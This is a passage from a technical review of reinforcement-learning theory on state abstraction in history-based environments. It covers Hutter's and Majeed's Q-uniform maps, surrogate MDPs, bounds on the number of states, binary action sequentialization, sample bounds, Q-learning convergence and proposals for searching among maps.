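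Each MDP had 64 states and 2 actions, with up to four states reachable from any other before the tiny probabilities were added. If the surrogate found the optimal policy, they discarded the MDP and generated another. The results therefore describe the losses only when the surrogate failed to find the optimal policy, and do not show how often it failed.

For the first conjecture, they generated 1,000 MDPs and tested whether losses were larger in rarer states. They found almost no linear relationship between the loss in a state and the negative logarithm of its long-run probability. Over nine settings, the correlation ranged from about −0.005 to 0.009. Only one coefficient, 0.009, had a p-value below 0.05. Majeed concludes that the conjecture is very unlikely to be true. The correlations are weak evidence for this, because an average can be bounded without any such linear relationship. However,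 the repeated example above disproves the conjecture for arbitrary B. In that example, B puts all of β's weight on the first history, where the loss is 8.915 and approaches 9 as ε goes to 0.

For the second conjecture, they calculated the average loss in another 1,000 MDPs, in which merged values differed by at most 2. The average loss exceeded 10 in most of these MDPs. Majeed takes this as evidence against the conjecture, but at γ = 0.9 a bound of ε/(1−γ) would allow an average loss of up to 20.

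He also reports that losses remained even when merged states had exactly equal values. That conflicts with Hutter's exact result, which rules out any loss when the merged states share the best action and every state has positive weight. Either the generated MDPs did not meet these conditions or the calculation contained an error.

The second conjecture is true. If B matches the long-run frequencies under the uplifted policy, the surrogate visits its states with those same frequencies and earns the same average reward, r̄, as the agent in the original MDP. Both v* and the value of the uplifted policy therefore average r̄/(1−γ) over these frequencies. Since v* is within ε/(1−γ) of V* everywhere, the average loss is at most ε/(1−γ). The experiments did not test this case because their weights were based on taking one action everywhere.

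The average bound allows large losses in rare states. It also requires weights that match the behaviour of the final policy, which depends on those weights.

Majeed repeated the experiments, this time requiring merged histories to have the same near-optimal actions, and every surrogate found the optimal policy. This stricter condition would rule out the merger in the table, where β is nearly optimal at history 2 but worthless at history 1. It is still only a conjecture that the condition guarantees a small loss in general, and the unexplained losses at equal values make the experimental support less certain.

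## Can an agent find and learn such an abstraction?

Theorem 8 assumes the agent already has a map ψ. An agent without one needs to know that a small Q-uniform map exists, how to learn the surrogate MDP from experience, and how to find the map. Hutter proved that such maps exist and bounded their size. Several results cover learning with a known map. Hutter and Majeed propose ways to find the map, but without proofs.

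### How many states are enough?

Hutter constructs a suitable map for any environment. The construction divides the range of action values into steps of width ε and rounds Q*(h,a) down to the nearest step for every action a. The state is the list of rounded values. Histories in the same state then have values within ε of each other for every action, so by Hutter's Theorem 7 the uplifted policy loses at most ε' = 2ε/(1−γ)².

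Action values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so each action has at most 1/(ε(1−γ)) + 1 rounded values. Substituting ε = ε'(1−γ)²/2 gives 2/(ε'(1−γ)³) + 1. This is at most 3/(ε'(1−γ)³) for any ε' up to 1/(1−γ), the largest possible loss. The number of states therefore satisfies

|S| ≤ (3/(ε'(1−γ)³))^|A|.

The bound is the same for every environment, however many observations or hidden states it has, but it is large. For γ = 0.9 and a loss of ε' = 1, which is a tenth of the largest possible value, the bound allows 3,000 rounded values per action. That makes 9 million states for two actions and about 6 × 10³⁴ for ten.

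A homomorphism needs fewer states because it can rename actions. The first abstract action can stand for the best original action, the second for the next best, and so on. The state then only has to record the rounded values in order of size, not which action has which value. For ten actions, this divides the number of states by almost 10!, or about 3.6 million, but more than 10²⁸ states remain.

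Hutter had hoped for a bound that grows only linearly with the number of actions, using states that record just the optimal value and the best action. The failure of V-uniform maps removed the basis for that hope.

The construction is also circular, as Hutter acknowledges. It uses Q*, and an agent that knew Q* could just take the action with the highest value. The theorem is still useful when an agent searches a collection of maps that includes one with nearly uniform action values. The agent can then ignore whether the merged process is Markov, which may let it find a much smaller model.

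### Splitting an action into binary choices

Hutter's bound grows exponentially with the number of actions. Majeed and Hutter removed this exponential growth in *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* (2020), and chapter 9 of Majeed's thesis adapts the work. Their method, action sequentialization, gives each action a code of d binary digits, where d is ten for 1,024 actions. If the number of actions is not a power of two, some actions get several codes.

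The agent chooses one digit at a time. After each digit except the last, a buffer between the agent and the environment repeats the latest observation and returns a reward of 0. After the last digit, the buffer carries out the action and passes on the real observation and reward. The discount factor for each digit is λ = γ^(1/d), so a complete action is still discounted by γ.

The value of choosing the i-th digit is γ^((d−i)/d) times the largest Q*(h,a) among the actions whose codes start with the digits chosen so far. For the last digit, this value is Q*(h,a). A policy that loses at most λ^(d−1)ε' in the binary problem therefore loses at most ε' in the original one.

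Only two choices remain at each step, so the exponent in Hutter's bound falls to 2. In exchange, the discount factor moves closer to 1, with 1−λ at least (1−γ)/(d+1−γ). Apart from rounding, the result is

|S| ≤ 4(d+1−γ)⁶ / (γ²ε'²(1−γ)⁶).

For 1,024 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε' = 1, this bound is about 5 × 10¹² states. Hutter's original bound for the same problem has more than 3,500 digits.

The bound can be tightened because it allows for values up to 1/(1−λ), about 95 in this example, while the binary problem's values are discounted copies of Q* and cannot exceed 10. Using the true range lowers the power of d+1−γ from 6 to 4 and reduces the bound in this example to about 5 × 10¹⁰ states.

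The binary problem also requires much more precision. The agent has to plan about 95 steps ahead instead of 10, and the rounding step shrinks from 0.005 to about 0.00005. The circularity remains because the map still depends on Q*.

### Learning the surrogate by counting

An agent that already has a Q-uniform map can count how often it takes action a in state s, and how often state s' and reward r' follow. In an MDP, the ratio of these counts converges to a fixed transition probability. Here the true probability may differ at every visit, because each visit to s follows a different history.

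Hutter's Theorem 12 gives conditions under which the ratio still approaches a surrogate's p(s'r'|sa). The surrogate's B weights each history by the probability that the agent reaches it and takes action a there, over all the steps so far. The theorem requires the observed frequency of each combination (s,a,s',r') to approach its average probability over time. It also requires that the share of all steps in which the agent takes action a in state s not shrink to zero. Stationary ergodic processes, whose statistics stay constant and whose long-run averages are the same in every run, meet both conditions for every state-action pair that can occur.

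These weights depend on the agent's behaviour and may keep changing as it learns. This does little harm if the map is Q-uniform, because Theorem 8 holds for any B.

However, the first condition can fail, for example when a coin toss at the start decides which of two sets of dynamics applies from then on. The agent's counts then reflect only one set, while the average probabilities mix the two. Theorem 12 also doesn't bound the number of samples the agent needs.

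In *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations*, Starre, Loog and colleagues (2022) study how many samples an agent needs in a finite MDP when it sees only abstract states. They first show that the samples can depend on one another. In their example, abstract state A contains raw states 1 and 2. From state 1, the process moves to B with probability 0.6 and to C with probability 0.4. After B, it returns to state 1. After C, its next move out of A leads to B with probability 0.4.

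Starting from state 1, the first move out of A leads to B with probability 0.6, and the second does so with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the two moves were independent, both would lead to B with probability 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312, but the actual probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

The usual sample bounds do not cover this case, because abstraction can make the samples both dependent and differently distributed. In an ordinary MDP, successive samples may be dependent, but the bounds hold because every visit to a state has the same distribution over next states. They also hold if the distributions differ but the samples are independent.

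Starre and colleagues instead compare each observed next state with its probability given the raw state that the agent was actually in. The expected difference is zero, whatever happened earlier. Such differences form a martingale difference sequence, and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far their sum can move from zero. After N visits to an abstract state-action pair, the estimated transition probabilities differ from the surrogate's by at most η in total, with probability at least

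1 − 2^|S| e^(−Nη²/8).

This surrogate weights raw states by how often the agent visited them, so the coin toss above causes no problem. The exponent would be −Nη²/2 for independent samples, so the new bound requires about four times as many visits.

To bound the value loss, Starre and colleagues assume that merged states have similar rewards and transition probabilities. This assumption can be replaced. The martingale argument needs only the probability of the next outcome given the past, so it applies equally to histories. Hutter's Theorem 7 accepts any weights, including the observed visit frequencies. If the agent also counts rewards and all its estimates are within η, a policy computed from them loses at most

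2ε/(1−γ)² + η/(1−γ)³.

The first term comes from the abstraction and the second from the limited data. At γ = 0.9, keeping the second term below 1 requires η = 0.001. With ten possible combinations of next state and reward, and 95% confidence for each pair, the inequality requires about 80 million visits to every pair. This is a worst-case figure, but it shows that even a small abstract model can require a lot of data.

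The agent must also be able to make those visits. Starre and colleagues combine their result with R-MAX, which encourages exploration by starting with optimistic estimates for untried actions. In an arbitrary environment, an early action may make some states unreachable, and then no exploration method can collect the missing samples.

### Q-learning beyond MDPs

An agent can also learn action values without estimating a model. Q-learning keeps a table q(s,a). After each step, it moves the entry for the current state and action a fraction α of the way towards r' + γ max q(s',a'), where the maximum is over next actions a'. Li, Walsh and Littman reported in 2006 that Q-learning can work for Q-uniform abstractions of finite MDPs. Chapter 7 of Majeed's thesis, adapted from a 2018 paper with Hutter, extends the result to history-dependent environments.

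If the map is exactly Q-uniform (ε = 0), the table converges to Q* with probability 1. The theorem also assumes that rewards are bounded and that every state remains reachable. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates α for each state-action pair must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares.

The main difficulty in the proof is that the expected target of an update depends on the history:

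F_h q(s,a) = Σ P_ψ(s'r'|ha) [ r' + γ max q(s',a') ].

If two tables differ by at most δ, their targets under the same F_h differ by at most γδ, so each F_h is a contraction. If the table already equals Q*, the target is by definition Q*(h,a), which is the same for every history in s under exact Q-uniformity. All the operators F_h therefore share one fixed point. The dynamics may change from visit to visit, but every update moves the table towards this fixed point on average. The remaining noise has mean zero and bounded variance, and the shrinking learning rates average it out.

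Majeed describes Q-uniformity as both necessary and sufficient. It is necessary for convergence to Q*, because a single table entry cannot equal several different action values, but without it learning might still converge to some other table. In 1994, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan showed that in processes with hidden states, the best policy can be arbitrarily better than any fixed deterministic policy based on the current observation. Their counterexamples violate Q-uniformity, so they are compatible with the theorem.

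Majeed tests the theorem on a key-entry task with two keys, x and y. The environment always rejects the wrong key. It accepts the right key with probability p, the larger of 0.01 and the share of accepted keys in the whole history. The state records only recent rejections. A wrong key gives a reward of −3, and the right key gives a reward that depends on p. The values below are for γ = 0.9.

| State | Right key | Reward for right key | Value of right key | Value of wrong key |
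|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: start, or last key accepted | x | 3 − γ − 2γp | 3 | −2.1 |
| 1: one rejection | x | 1 − 3γp | 1 | −3 |
| 2: two or more rejections in a row | y | −3γp | 0 | −3 |

In state 1, for example, acceptance leads to state 0, which is worth 3, and rejection leads to state 2, which is worth 0. The right key therefore has the value 1 − 3γp + 3γp = 1 for every p. The transition probabilities depend on the entire history, but the action values depend only on the state. (The thesis prints −2 for the wrong key in state 0, but its equations give −3 + γ = −2.1.)

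Majeed started the table at zero and averaged the learning curves over 50 runs. Q-learning learned the action values despite the changing dynamics, as it did in the four-state example described earlier. Both tests use rewards designed to cancel the effect of the history exactly.

The proof does not extend directly to approximate Q-uniformity, because the operators F_h would no longer share a fixed point. Majeed left this case open. He warned that merging histories with different action values is a form of function approximation, under which Q-learning sometimes diverges.

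*Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) addresses part of the problem by giving conditions under which Q-learning converges when the dynamics are ergodic but not Markov. If the limit is the optimal table of a surrogate weighted by long-run visit frequencies, it is within ε/(1−γ) of Q* by Hutter's Theorem 7. The paper also describes an earlier result that Q-learning converges for agents that use a finite window of recent measurements as their state. That limit is near-optimal under filter stability, which means roughly that the initial belief about the hidden state has less and less effect on later beliefs.

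### Searching for the map

An agent cannot judge a map from its surrogate MDP alone, because even a map that merges all histories into one state produces an MDP with consistent optimal values. Hutter therefore proposes comparing each map with a finer one. If splitting the states leaves the action values unchanged, the coarser map is better because it has fewer states. If the values change, the coarser map may have merged histories that should be separate.

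Two maps may divide histories so that neither is finer than the other. Their product, which records both states at once, is finer than both, so they can be compared against it. A map whose action values match those of the product is better than one whose values do not, and if both match, the smaller map is better.

In chapter 10 of his thesis, Majeed turns this idea into a search procedure. The agent keeps one candidate map and repeatedly compares it with a competitor. For each comparison, it runs Q-learning on the same history with the candidate, the competitor and their product, then rejects the losing map. The basic version assumes unlimited data and a countable collection of maps that contains the coarsest Q-uniform one. Majeed gives no proof that the procedure converges. His convergence theorem for Q-learning does not apply to most of the comparisons, since many of the maps will not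 be Q-uniform.

Real data also require approximate comparisons, which can be inconsistent. One map's values may be within ε of a second map's, and the second's within ε of a third's, while the first and third differ by more than ε. Majeed restores consistency by sorting maps into groups one at a time, but the groups can then depend on the order in which the agent encounters the maps. Another version selects the map whose action values are closer to those of the product. It is meant to work even if the collection contains no Q-uniform map, but Majeed only conjectures that it ranks all maps consistently.

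His other proposal uses the minimum description length principle, which balances a model's accuracy against its complexity. Each map receives the score

mean squared prediction error + α × length of the shortest program that computes the map,

and the agent chooses the map with the lowest score. Here α sets the penalty for complexity, and the error compares the estimated action values with the discounted rewards that the agent went on to receive. No algorithm can compute the shortest program length in general, so a practical version would need a simpler measure of complexity. The error term has a flaw too. Q-learning estimates the rewards of optimal behaviour, but the observed rewards come from an agent that is still exploring. Even a perfect map can therefore have a large error.

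Hutter also suggests adapting existing algorithms that choose among a countable set of maps. The BLB algorithm of Maillard, Munos and Ryabko (2011) and its successors assume that at least one map gives a Markov process. Their regret, the total reward lost while learning, grows roughly as n^(1/2) to n^(2/3) over n steps, depending on the algorithm. Hutter expects that a surrogate MDP could replace the Markov assumption if the observed frequencies converge fast enough. But these algorithms maximise average reward, while his theorems concern discounted reward, so one or the other would have to change first.
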